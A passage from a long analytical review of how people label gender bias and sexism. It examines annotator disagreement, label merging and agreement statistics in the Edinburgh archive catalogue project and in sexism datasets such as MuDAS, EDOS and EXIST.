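The written instructions allowed both. One example was "Mr. Arthur Cane and Mrs. Cane", which counted as an omission because the wife has no first name. Initials were enough, according to a note. The instructions did not specify where else an annotator should look. Annotators judging the gender of a name, by contrast, were told to rely only on pronouns and roles in the same field of the catalogue entry. A similar rule for omissions would probably have prevented this disagreement.

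A3's rule suits someone who reads the whole collection and can find Mrs. Cane's first name a page later, while the other rule suits a visitor who arrives at one description from a search. The other rule is also better for training a classifier that processes descriptions one at a time, because a name given elsewhere is not part of its input.

In the files they shared, the lead annotator applied the omission label 4,635 times and A3 applied it 2,290 times. A3's lower count could be explained by excusing many incomplete names, but that would not explain why 914 of A3's omission labels, or 40%, had no match among the lead annotator's.

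A4 followed the same rule about names as the lead annotator, but their F1 was 0.41, barely above the 0.40 between the lead annotator and A3, who followed a different rule. A3 and A4 agreed most, at 0.48, despite their different rules. The pairs had different files in common, so the small gaps don't mean much. Still, the rule about names evidently explains only part of the disagreement. Other causes may include mistakes, annotators highlighting different passages for the same reason, and differences of opinion about what a description should have mentioned.

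A3 also had an unusual approach to honours and achievements. The scheme's "empowering" label was meant for reclaimed words such as "queer", but A3 used it 80 times in other ways, including for women's honours. She labelled men's honours as stereotypes, on the grounds that the catalogue consistently dwelt on such details about men and was vaguer about areas of life in which women had predominated. That is a reasonable criticism of a catalogue, but someone judging a single description would be unlikely to see a man's medal as a stereotype. This approach may be one reason she found more stereotypes than the others, with 1,044 to the lead annotator's 732 in the files they shared and 195 to A4's 94.

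### How five sets of labels became one

To train a classifier, the researchers merged the five sets of labels. They first spent an hour looking through each annotator's labels for patterns and common mistakes, then checked by hand wherever annotators had labelled the same words differently. For names and gendered words with three annotators, they used the majority's label. For stereotypes, omissions and job titles, they kept every label except obvious mistakes. When annotators had put the same label on overlapping passages, the researchers kept only the longer one.

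This reduced the number of annotations from 76,543 to 55,260. The 21,283 removed were duplicates, each with a matching or overlapping label that stayed in the dataset, so their removal doesn't mean that the researchers rejected the annotators' judgements.

For stereotypes and omissions, one annotator's label was normally enough. Havens reports that when she reviewed the disagreements, more than one annotator's label often seemed correct for the same words. *Beyond Explanation* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that disagreements over subjective labels may reflect conflicting but equally valid interpretations. Keeping all the labels fits this view better than a majority vote would.

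The merged set preserves only one side of a disagreement. If one annotator labels a passage a stereotype and another sees nothing wrong with it, the merged set includes the label but not the second opinion. The annotator most willing to apply the label therefore sets the threshold for each passage. Havens and colleagues planned to publish the annotators' separate sets as well, which would let other researchers recover the missing opinions.

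When merging the labels, the researchers also dropped all 80 of A3's "empowering" labels, because they did not fit the definition, but only nine of her 1,098 stereotype labels. The merged set therefore probably still has many men's honours labelled as stereotypes, without the labels on women's honours that balanced them.

Generalization is a special case because the researchers rewrote its definition during merging, to separate it from gendered role, and evidently relabelled many words. In the files that the lead annotator had labelled, the merged set has 1,775 generalizations. The three annotators who used the label together account for at most 601 of these, so about two thirds or more must come from the revision. A classifier trained on this label therefore mostly learns a definition that the annotators did not have when they were labelling.

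Havens and colleagues write that they left one annotator's labels for names out of the merged set because of common mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the published counts, in which more than 99% of every annotator's name labels have a match in the merged set. That includes the labels of A1, who often labelled names differently from the others.

### Did the classifiers beat the people?

In their 2025 paper, Havens and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with the merged set. For stereotypes and omissions, the average precision was 0.996, meaning that the merged set contained nearly every label an annotator had applied. Precision was this high because the researchers built the set by keeping the annotators' labels, rejecting only 52 of about 14,400 as obvious mistakes. It would have been just as high if the annotators had disagreed about everything.

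Recall was much lower, at 0.66, because each annotator missed or passed over many labels that another applied. F1 was 0.79, compared with an average of 0.43 between pairs of annotators.

An invented example shows that merging alone can produce such a rise. Suppose again that two annotators mark 40 and 50 descriptions as biased, with 20 in common, giving an F1 of 0.44. Keeping every description that either of them marked produces a merged set of 70. Measured against this set, both annotators have a precision of 1, their recall is 40/70 and 50/70, and their F1 scores are 0.73 and 0.83. The average F1 has risen from 0.44 to 0.78.

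The classifiers that Havens and colleagues trained on the merged set were simple by current standards. They represented each description by the words in it, giving more weight to unusual words and ignoring word order. The researchers avoided large pre-trained models because those could have brought in biases from other texts. They trained each classifier on four fifths of the descriptions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every description.

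The basic version reached an F1 of 0.747. Adding the output of other classifiers that marked gendered words, names and job titles raised this to at most 0.761. Havens and colleagues point out that all versions scored higher than the agreement between people. Havens, Hosker and colleagues had already charted the two kinds of score side by side in *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences* (2023).

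| Compared | Measured against | F1, stereotype | F1, omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Another annotator | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One annotator | Merged set, including her own labels | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Basic classifier | Merged set | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Best classifier for each label | Merged set | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The classifiers and the annotators had different targets, so the comparison does not show that the classifiers were better at recognising bias. The score of 0.43 measures how well one annotator predicts another, who may have a different threshold or a different rule about names. The classifiers only had to predict the merged set, and they had thousands of examples of it to learn from. Measured against the merged set, the annotators did slightly better overall than the classifiers (0.79 to 0.76), but that comparison favours the annotators because the merged set included their own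 labels.

The unit is different too. The classifiers labelled whole descriptions, so unlike the annotators they could not lose points for highlighting different sentences.

The training data had 4,032 omission labels, which is about a third of the descriptions if, as seems likely, each label stands for one description. A program that labelled every description an omission would then have a precision of 0.34, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.51. This F1 would also be higher than the agreement between annotators, even though the program ignores the text.

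The 0.43 is an unweighted average of the scores for three pairs of annotators, so the 57 files that A3 and A4 shared count as much as the 485 that A3 shared with the lead annotator. Pooling all the labels instead gives an F1 of about 0.50 for stereotypes and 0.41 for omissions.

The classifiers' scores are evidence that the merged labels are not mostly random, because no program could learn random labels from the words in a description. Of the labels the best classifier applied, 89% were also in the merged set, but it missed a third of the labels in that set. Descriptions from the same collection probably resemble each other, which would have made the task easier if some collections were split between the training and test data.

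Havens (2024), in *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases*, concludes that annotating gender bias can be automated, but that the subjectivity of bias makes it hard to generalise any one approach. The first claim is true if automating annotation means reproducing most of this team's merged labels in this catalogue. To compare a classifier with a person fairly, researchers could merge two annotators' labels, train the classifier on them, and test whether the classifier or the third annotator came closer to the merged labels on descriptions the classifier had not seen.

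### Ten heritage professionals discuss the labels

Havens and colleagues also asked people who look after the collections what they thought of the labels. They invited 14 of the university's heritage staff to a two-hour workshop, and ten came, most of them archivists. They published the results in 2025 but had probably held the workshop by July 2023, when they presented similar findings. In the first hour, participants discussed three labelled descriptions chosen to illustrate the scheme.

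The stereotype label caused the most debate, over the description of newspaper cuttings mentioned earlier. Florence Jewel Baillie, apparently the Jewel who took an interest in her husband's work, had kept these cuttings on housekeeping and other subjects. One participant doubted that the description was a stereotype and said the label could do Baillie "a huge injustice" if housekeeping had been her life's mission. A reader can't tell from the description whether it had been.

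Another participant asked why "housekeeping" did not have the occupation label. It was left out because the scheme defined an occupation as a job title for which someone was paid. Havens and colleagues accepted the criticism, writing that the label had reinforced the under-documentation of women's work that it was meant to counteract. "Housekeeping" could therefore be read as a sign of a cataloguer's condescension, as a woman's real interest, or as work that the researchers had failed to count.

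How much of a description people see also matters in Baillie's case. In the main text of the 2022 paper, Havens and colleagues quote the passage about her husband's work only as far as the committees and the houses for missionaries on leave. Their appendix includes the next sentence, where she is also credited with a preface to one of his books and a foreword to another. She still appears as her husband's helper, but readers of the longer version have more reason to doubt that the description reduces her to a stereotype.

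Participants at Havens and colleagues' workshop also worried about losing the title "Mrs." The annotators' instructions gave "Mrs. John Williams" as an example of an omission, because it gives the husband's name and hides the wife's. One participant said that the title is sometimes all that remains. If a record mentions only a "Mrs. MacDonald", deleting "Mrs." removes what little identity the record gives her. Another knew of a woman in a painting whom researchers had identified because the description called her "Mrs." and her husband was better documented. She turned out to have brought a lot of money to the marriage, which helped the couple build an art collection.

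These remarks don't contradict the label, since "Mrs. MacDonald" can be both an omission and a useful clue. The participants had assumed that the researchers wanted to remove whatever they labelled, and the researchers had to correct them. Annotators may assume the same. Someone who expects a label to lead to deletion might apply it less readily than someone who expects it to lead to an explanatory note.

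Another discussion was about ethnicity, not gender. A person in the archive's records had called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term now considered derogatory, and a present-day member of the community asked the archive to replace it with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". The participant who told the story wondered whether the decision belonged to the current community or to the person who had used the term. Another participant mentioned terms that trans people once used for themselves but that are offensive today, and wanted to keep them as part of trans history.

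The group agreed that it was best to include as many terms as possible and explain them, though some complained that this makes descriptions clumsy. Wilson similarly observes in *Inclusive Cataloguing* that a term can offend one user of a catalogue and help another find material. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections (2025)* describes a tool that adds historical background to contentious terms instead of deleting them and has processed over 7.9 million records. But explaining a term doesn't settle whether a dataset should label it biased, and a cataloguer who agreed with both sides could not express that with one label.

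In the second hour, participants saw which collections had the most stereotypes and omissions according to the classifiers. One suspected that the high numbers for the Roslin slide collection came from a problem with the data. Another found them unsurprising, because the slides dated from the height of empire and their descriptions contained gendered language. This participant was also fascinated to see the papers of Godfrey Thomson on the list and thought his early work on eugenics might be the reason, but wanted to investigate further. His papers may instead be there because the classifier had learned from A3 to treat men's honours as stereotypes. Collection totals cannot settle this, so someone would have to read the descriptions that the classifier picked out.

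The workshop was useful for collecting reasons, but it cannot show how common each opinion is, because participants heard one another's views before giving their own and nobody counted how many agreed. Some participants called the discussion "intimidating" and "self-revealing", and Havens and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged people from speaking.

### One archive and a group of women

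The annotators were all women, and the workshop participants described themselves as "female", "cisgender female" or "female-ish". A difference between men and women therefore cannot explain the annotators' low agreement scores. The annotators also had similar academic backgrounds and the same instructions, yet they still disagreed often. This is consistent with the surveys, in which a reader's gender was a poor guide to what they would call sexist.

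The project cannot show how men, or people with no training in archives or gender studies, would have labelled the same descriptions. Havens and colleagues explain that they chose annotators from those who applied and were available. They also defend the selection, arguing that labels made by women challenge a catalogue written largely from men's point of view. This is a reason to be interested in these women's judgements, but it does not show that other readers would share them.

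The catalogue belongs to one Scottish university and is in British English, and the researchers annotated the first fifth of it rather than a random sample. The lead annotator also helped design the labels and later checked them for accuracy, so the merged set is not independent of her views. In the files she labelled, her labels include 83% of the merged set's omissions, compared with 66% for A4 and 40% for A3 in the files they labelled. Only three people judged stereotypes, and their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so replacing one of them could change the average considerably.

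## Agreement figures from large labelled collections

In Edinburgh, only three people judged each kind of bias, and some of their disagreements came from rules about names in a catalogue. Datasets of social media posts are larger, so their agreement scores are more precise. For one of them, researchers also tested how often annotators agreed with themselves. The annotators judged whether short posts were sexist, not whether descriptions were gender biased.

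### Three annotators for each Arabic dialect

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) presents MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment "sexist" or "not sexist". The guidelines defined a comment as sexist if it belittled women, discriminated against them, encouraged stereotypes of them or excused harming them. This definition included benevolent sexism, such as the remark that a woman is a jewel a man must guard.

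The comments come from 68 videos on subjects like divorce, women's work and the hijab. Sexist comments are a small share of what people post, so Bazaid and Zubiaga used a small language model to predict which ones were sexist and sampled more of those. Comments predicted to be sexist made up 17% of all the comments collected and 42% of the sample.

The annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. In the first pilot, anyone living in the relevant country could take part. Some participants' labels "diverged markedly" from the others'. These participants included a person of another nationality and a national who was born and lived outside the region, though it isn't clear how someone living abroad met the residence rule. After that pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted only citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. After three pilots, they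 chose two men and one woman for each dialect, all aged 20 to 31.

The stricter rule is reasonable because someone who grew up elsewhere may misread the dialect or miss an allusion. But the researchers adopted it after seeing people disagree, and it also excludes people from elsewhere who understood the comments but had different views about women. It therefore probably raised the measured agreement, though Bazaid and Zubiaga give no agreement scores for the pilots that would show by how much. Their results describe agreement among young people with similar backgrounds, and a Moroccan who grew up in France might well have disagreed with them more often.

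No annotator chose "sexist" for 41.6% of the comments. One annotator chose it for 16.1%, two for 18.1% and all three for 24.3%. All three chose it for a comment in which a pharmacist remarks that most psychiatric medication goes to spinsters and divorced women. None chose it for a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslims. They split two to one over a comment saying that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children.

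Kappa follows from these four percentages. Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous comment, but only one pair agrees on a contested one:

observed agreement = 0.659 + (0.342 / 3) = 0.773

Across all comments, 41.7% of the labels are "sexist", so two labels drawn at random would match slightly more than half the time:

chance agreement = 0.417² + 0.583² = 0.514

kappa = (0.773 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.53

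This version is Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators and, like alpha, calculates chance agreement from everybody's labels pooled together.

### Consistent annotators who disagree

Bazaid and Zubiaga checked in two ways whether careless annotation could explain the kappa of 0.53. They hid 450 test comments among the rest, each with a label that followed clearly from the guidelines. The annotators got 98.3% of these right on average, and the least accurate got 95.3%. The researchers also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, apparently 32 for each dialect. Annotators gave these the same label as before 93.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86.

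The repeated comments are better evidence than the test comments, which show that the annotators were paying attention and understood the guidelines, but not that they would label harder comments consistently. Annotators differed from their own earlier label 6.6% of the time, while two annotators of the same dialect differed from each other 22.7% of the time. If the three had held the same views and differed only through slips and changes of mind, they would have disagreed with each other about as rarely as with themselves. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people.

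However, few comments were repeated. With three annotators per comment, the repeats produced 288 second labels, 19 of which differed from the first. Even if those labels were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of change would be about 4% to 10%. For a single annotator who changed 2 of 32 labels, it would be about 2% to 20%, which is too wide to show which annotators were less consistent.

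Bazaid and Zubiaga do not report how many of the 96 repeated comments were contested, but if the repeats were typical of the dataset, about 33 were. If all 19 label changes fell on those comments, annotators changed nearly a fifth of their labels on contested comments. Some two-to-one votes would then reflect one person's indecision rather than a firm difference of opinion.

The annotators also differed in how often they chose "sexist", from 32.4% of comments to 55.3%. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators may have had different thresholds, and the published rates allow a rough test of this. If the three annotators for a dialect ranked all the comments in the same order, from least to most sexist, and differed only in where they drew the line, they would disagree only about the comments between the lowest line and the highest. The share of contested comments would then equal the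 gap between the highest and lowest rates.

| Dialect | Range of "sexist" rates | Contested if only thresholds differed | Actually contested | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 36.7–49.2% | 12.5% | 37.8% | 0.49 |
| Egyptian | 32.4–36.2% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 0.57 |
| Moroccan | 33.2–55.3% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 0.53 |

Different thresholds for choosing "sexist" could explain much of the disagreement among the Moroccan annotators but hardly any among the Egyptians, who chose the label about equally often and still disagreed on 29.5% of the comments. Thresholds could account for 3.8 percentage points of that disagreement, and inconsistency at the rate suggested by the repeats would account for roughly 10 more. About half of the contested Egyptian comments would remain unexplained.

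The Egyptian annotators must often have called different comments sexist. They may have had different ideas of what sexism is, with one objecting more to insults and another to statements about a wife's duties. Or they may have interpreted some comments differently, especially those that depend on the video. The labels don't show why they disagreed, because the annotators recorded only yes or no.

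### Which kinds of sexism people disagree about

EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) has more detailed labels. For this dataset, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) collected 20,000 English posts, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that promotes itself as a home for free speech, including far-right speech. They defined sexist content as implicit or explicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another part of their identity.

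The 19 annotators were all women, trained to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs. Three annotators labelled each post. If they did not all agree on whether it was sexist, an expert decided. The experts were two of the researchers and two of the most experienced annotators.

Kirk and colleagues report no kappa, but one can be calculated from a later study, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024). It compared the final labels with the label most annotators chose and the label fewest chose. The majority's label differed from the final one on 3.36% of posts and the minority's on 14.91%. When annotators disagreed on a post, exactly one of these two labels must differ from the final one, so they disagreed on 18.3% of posts. The experts sided with the lone dissenter on nearly a fifth of these. Since 24.4% of posts count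 as sexist under the majority's label and 27.9% under the minority's, kappa is about 0.68.

The way Kirk and colleagues selected annotators probably contributed to this higher score. Everyone had to pass a test of 200 posts with known answers, so people whose idea of sexism differed much from the researchers' were excluded. The researchers also gave 200 such posts to 176 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' majority label was right for 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others, so they called nearly everything sexist. The trained annotators' majority label was right for 96% of all the posts. These were probably the same posts used to select the trained annotators, which would favour them in the comparison but could hardly explain such a large gap. It is unclear whether the crowdworkers were careless or had a much lower threshold for calling a post sexist.

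EDOS sorts its 4,854 sexist posts into 11 categories. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the annotators split over whether a post was sexist, for the six subtler categories. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) reports how often all three annotators gave different labels when choosing a category.

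| Category | Posts | Split over whether sexist | Three different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backhanded compliments | 91 | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Gender stereotypes and "natural" differences | 596 | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | 56.1% | 50.5% |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| Supporting discrimination against women as a group | 368 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
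| Casual use of gendered slurs | 910 | 30.5% | 21.5% |
| Threats of harm | 80 | not given | 43.7% |
| Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 286 | not given | 40.2% |
| Incitement to harm | 363 | not given | 39.1% |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 | not given | 33.6% |
| Descriptive attacks | 1,024 | not given | 32.1% |

Backhanded compliments were the most disputed on both counts. Khan and colleagues write in their appendix that condescending explanations had 85.7% full disagreement, but that number appears in their results for AI models. The figure for human annotators is 57.4%. (Their percentages for dehumanising attacks add up to only 95%, so at least one of those is also wrong.)

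Because there are only 91 backhanded compliments, the 95% confidence interval for the 72.5% runs from about 63% to 81%. For the 68 condescending explanations, it runs from about 44% to 67%. The exact order of the subtler categories is therefore uncertain, but casual slurs were clearly less disputed than the rest.

Annotators disagreed about whether a post was sexist for 46% of the posts in the six subtler categories. Combining this figure with the totals from Pandya and colleagues gives about 17% for the five openly hostile categories. Survey readers also disagreed more about subtle wording than about open insults. For threats and attacks, annotators mostly agreed that the post was sexist but often disagreed about the category. A violent message can be a threat, an incitement and an aggressive attack at once, but annotators could choose only one category.

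For 72 of the 91 backhanded compliments, no two annotators gave the same label, so an expert must have chosen the category. A classifier trained on these examples mostly learns what a few experts consider a backhanded compliment.

Pandya and colleagues reviewed 100 EDOS posts on which annotators had disagreed, to find out how much of the disagreement was due to carelessness. They judged 76% of the disagreements valid, meaning that someone could explain and justify the minority's label. Most of these arose because several categories suited the post. In one example, a man writes "Thank God my wife is not like that, this lady is crazy". Two annotators found nothing sexist in it, and the third called it a backhanded compliment. Pandya and colleagues accept the third label because the man praises his wife by belittling another woman.

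The 76% probably understates carelessness, because an annotator who clicks without thinking will sometimes choose a label that somebody else can justify. A single expert made the judgements. Pandya and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, an old language model, whether the minority's label was valid and, if so, why. Its answers matched the expert's 87% of the time, but asking a model for a justification encourages it to find one. Still, the result agrees with the evidence from MuDAS that most disagreement is not simply inattention.

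Some of the labelling problems in EDOS arose because annotators saw each post without the conversation around it. Two of the researchers reread 100 posts that the ten best classifiers had all got wrong, and judged 24 of the dataset's labels to be mistaken. They thought nine of those 24 posts could be labelled either way, depending on the context or on how one read the guidelines. For example, when someone calls a particular woman stupid, a reader often can't tell whether the writer is criticising her or using her to make a point about women. Because these 100 posts were unusually difficult, the error rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.

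### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The kappas of 0.68 for EDOS and 0.53 for MuDAS do not show that the EDOS annotators were better, because agreement also depends on the texts and guidelines. ArMIS, an older Arabic dataset of 964 tweets, illustrates the problem. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports that its three annotators described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. The dataset was created to study how such differences affect judgements of sexism. Its kappa is 0.525, almost the same as for MuDAS, whose annotators had to share a nationality, a birthplace and a country of residence. This similarity does not show that choosing people with opposing views has no effect on agreement, since the two projects also used different texts and guidelines, and the ArMIS tweets may have been easier to judge.

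Unanimous agreement also depends on the number of annotators. Pandya and colleagues examined a dataset of tweets called "Call me sexist, but...", in which all five annotators of a tweet agreed in 66% of cases. This is stronger agreement than the 65.9% for MuDAS, which had three annotators per item, because five people are less likely to be unanimous than three. Pairs of annotators agreed on average at least 80% of the time, compared with 77% in MuDAS.

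Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which texts to keep. MuDAS includes 414 of the clear test comments, and without them the contested share would rise from 34% to about 36%. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an extreme case, an Algerian dataset that includes only comments on which all three annotators agreed. Agreement on the published comments is therefore perfect, but it does not show how often Algerian readers disagree.

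Different datasets measure different things. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, reviewed research on online sexism and misogyny and found no agreed definition of either; many studies adapted the definition to their own aims. Guest and colleagues' 2021 dataset of Reddit posts labels misogyny, which Kirk and colleagues describe as hatred of women and treat as narrower than sexism. A backhanded compliment might count as sexist in EDOS but not as misogynistic under a narrow definition, so a post that is easy to label in one project could be difficult in another. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had new people relabel test posts from EDOS and the Reddit dataset, which at least holds the annotators constant.

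Comparisons with the Edinburgh catalogue are harder still. Agreement on the label "sexist", converted to F1, is about 0.73 for MuDAS and 0.76 for EDOS, against an average of 0.43 for the stereotype and omission labels in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh figure may be lower because people find it harder to agree about bias in archive descriptions. But the Edinburgh annotators also had to highlight overlapping passages, whereas the others only had to answer yes or no about a short post.

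## Statistical studies of which annotators give which labels

Most bias datasets cannot show whether different kinds of people label differently. MuDAS had only nine annotators, all young, and the EDOS annotators were all women. EXIST, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets, has 725 annotators from 45 countries who gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues presented it in *Overview of EXIST 2023* as part of a campaign to promote research on detecting sexism online.

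Six people, a woman and a man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over), labelled each of the 6,920 tweets in the training set. The merged label is "sexist" if at least four of them chose it. If they split three to three, the tweet has no merged label.

The EXIST instructions defined "sexist" unusually broadly. Tahaei and Bergler (2024) explain in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection* that a tweet counts if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One example is a teacher's remark about a pupil who couldn't believe he had lost a race to a girl. In MuDAS, by contrast, Bazaid and Zubiaga treated a woman's own account of mistreatment as not sexist. An EXIST annotator who used the everyday meaning of "sexist" would therefore answer "no" to some tweets that the instructions counted as "yes", whatever they thought about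 women.

### What the 92% contains

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, used EXIST to estimate how much a label depends on the tweet and how much on the annotator. Their mixed-effects model predicts the odds of the answer "sexist", meaning its probability divided by the probability of "not sexist". On a logarithmic scale, the model adds up several parts:

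log-odds of "sexist" = baseline + demographic effects + tweet effect + annotator effect

A demographic effect is the same for everybody in a group, such as women or people with a master's degree. The tweet effect is how readily people in general call a given tweet sexist. The annotator effect is how readily one person uses the label, after allowing for the tweets they read and the groups they belong to. The language of the tweet also has a small effect.

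Mohammadi and colleagues write that tweets account for 92% of the variance and demographics for 8%, although in one place they say the 8% also includes residual error. Their published variances do not support either figure. They give 92% (92.3% before rounding) only if the differences between individual annotators are counted in the tweets' share.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
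|---|---|---|
| Differences between tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Differences between annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

In a logistic model, the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, rather than estimated from the data. It represents the unpredictability that remains once the tweet and the annotator are known.

This total excludes demographic effects. Their variance is roughly 0.2, less than 1% of the total, when calculated from the published effects and the number of annotators in each group, which an appendix lists. The 8% therefore seems to greatly overstate how much demographics matter, and the 92% to understate how much individual differences matter.

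If a typical man has a 50% chance of labelling a tweet sexist, the model predicts a 51% chance for an otherwise identical woman and a 91% chance for an annotator whose personal tendency to label tweets sexist is one standard deviation above the average.

These percentages are approximate. Mohammadi and colleagues gave more weight to labels from rare groups and do not report how much this changed the variances.

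The gender effect was not statistically significant, but the model could easily have missed a modest one. With about 650 annotators who differ this much, the 95% confidence interval for women's chance on that same tweet would span at least 42% to 60%.

Mohammadi and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with only the demographic effects. It predicted 49% of the labels correctly, about as well as tossing a coin. Yet every demographic effect was highly significant, because the model treated the dozens of labels from each person as if they came from different people.

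### Do men and women disagree more than chance would predict?

A gender effect in the model would show only that women and men use the label at different rates. They could use it equally often and still apply it to different tweets. One way to check for this is to compare the majority label of the three women who read each tweet with that of the three men.

Two teams compared the majority label among women with the majority label among men, and came to opposite conclusions. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the two majorities agreed on 74% of tweets, which they took as a sign of consistency between the genders. Jimenez-Martinez, Lopez-Nava and Montes-y-Gómez, in *Enhancing the Detection of Sexist Messages through a Multi-Profile-Based Ensemble Approach*, used only the 3,660 Spanish tweets. Both majorities called 36% of these sexist and 39% not sexist, and they differed on the other 25%.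 The researchers called this a significant discrepancy in perception, although 75% agreement is almost the same as 74%.

Neither team worked out how often two groups of three would disagree if gender made no difference. Suppose that each of the six annotators has the same probability p of calling a tweet sexist. A trio has a "sexist" majority if all three choose the label or exactly two do:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

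The two trios differ if one has a "sexist" majority and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 2q(1 − q).

| Probability that each annotator says "sexist" | Probability that a trio's majority does | Probability that two trios differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 5% |

A mixture of clear and borderline tweets could therefore easily produce 25% disagreement between trios with no gender difference at all.

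The individual votes would allow a more direct check. If the six annotators split three to three, dividing them into two trios always produces different majorities. If they split four to two, the majorities differ in 40% of the possible divisions, and with a more lopsided vote they never differ. So if 13% of tweets in a dataset split three to three and 30% split four to two, the majorities would differ on 25% of tweets by chance. Neither team reports these shares, but anyone with the data could count them and compare the division into women and men with the nine other ways of dividing the same six people into trios.

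The Spanish results do suggest that neither gender had a much lower threshold for calling a tweet sexist. Women alone called 13% of the tweets sexist and men alone 12%, a difference of about 37 tweets, which could easily be due to chance. Jimenez-Martinez and colleagues noticed that the tweets only women called sexist often had a humorous tone and dismissed women's opinions, while those only men called sexist often mocked men. Women and men may react to different things, but the researchers give only one example of each kind, and some tweets would split the trios this way by chance.

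In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared women's and men's ratings in four datasets, none of them about sexism. Annotators rated the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of short texts, and how certain a writer was that a statement was true. The researchers measured the difference between women's and men's ratings, then shuffled the annotators into random groups up to 10,000 times to see how often a difference of that size occurred by chance.

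Only the sentiment ratings differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.02), with men choosing "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. Women did not agree significantly more with other women than with men in any of the tasks. Men seemed much more likely to find no emotion in the headlines, but there were only three men and three women, so one or two people with extreme labelling habits could have accounted for the whole difference.

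Mohammadi and colleagues cite this study to support their finding on gender, but the support is weak. Biester and colleagues point out that people may judge texts about their own group differently and that their result does not extend to every task. *P1SCO* (2026), which had people mark the social dimensions they saw in online posts, found a highly significant difference between the labels that men and women chose. However, its chi-squared test has the same weakness as the simpler EXIST model, because it treats many labels from one person as separate opinions.

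### Age, ethnicity and country

Jimenez-Martinez and colleagues found less disagreement between age groups (8%) than between men and women (25%), and concluded that age matters less. But the two figures come from different sets of tweets. Each tweet had only two annotators from each age group, so there was no majority label when they disagreed. For the age comparison, the researchers therefore kept only the 1,333 tweets on which the two annotators agreed in all three age groups.

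Keeping only the tweets on which both members of each pair agreed, for all three pairs, removed most of the difficult tweets. If each annotator has a 90% chance of giving a particular answer to a tweet, all three pairs will agree internally 55% of the time, but if the chance is 70%, they will do so only 20% of the time. The mixed-effects model used all the tweets and also found no significant effect of age.

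Ethnicity and country appear to have large effects in the model. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the first effect to Black annotators' experience of discrimination.

But all 35 Black annotators in the model lived in Africa, compared with only five of the white annotators, so the effects of being Black and of living in Africa are almost impossible to separate. Multiplying the two effects gives a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of using the label that a white annotator in Europe has. If anything, then, the Black annotators in this dataset were less likely to use it. The comparison also depends on only 35 Black annotators, none of whom labelled Spanish tweets.

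Tahaei and Bergler compared raw percentages without testing for significance. Black annotators called 41% of tweets sexist, and multiracial annotators 54%. The Black annotators worked in English, and their rate was the same as the average for all English tweets. The average for Spanish tweets was 49%.

Among the nine most common countries, the rate ranged from 39% for Poland to 51% for Italy. Tahaei and Bergler say each country had more than 1,000 annotators, but they must mean labels, because the whole dataset had 725 annotators. A country with 1,000 labels would have only about 18 people. Given how much individuals differ, nine random groups of 18 people would typically show a gap of about 11 percentage points between the highest and the lowest, so the observed gap of 12 points is weak evidence of a difference between countries.

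Culture may still matter in a way these comparisons miss. Only 24% of the people who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries, compared with 64% for Spanish. Some disagreement about English tweets may therefore be about what an idiom or allusion means, not about sexism.

### How often each annotator says "sexist"

The annotator effect in the model corresponds to how often a person uses the label. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) calculated this rate for each of the 348 people who labelled English tweets. The rates ranged from 10.5% to 93%, with an average of 41.8%. The range was much narrower in MuDAS, but MuDAS had only nine annotators, and a group of nine will nearly always have a narrower range than a group of 348.

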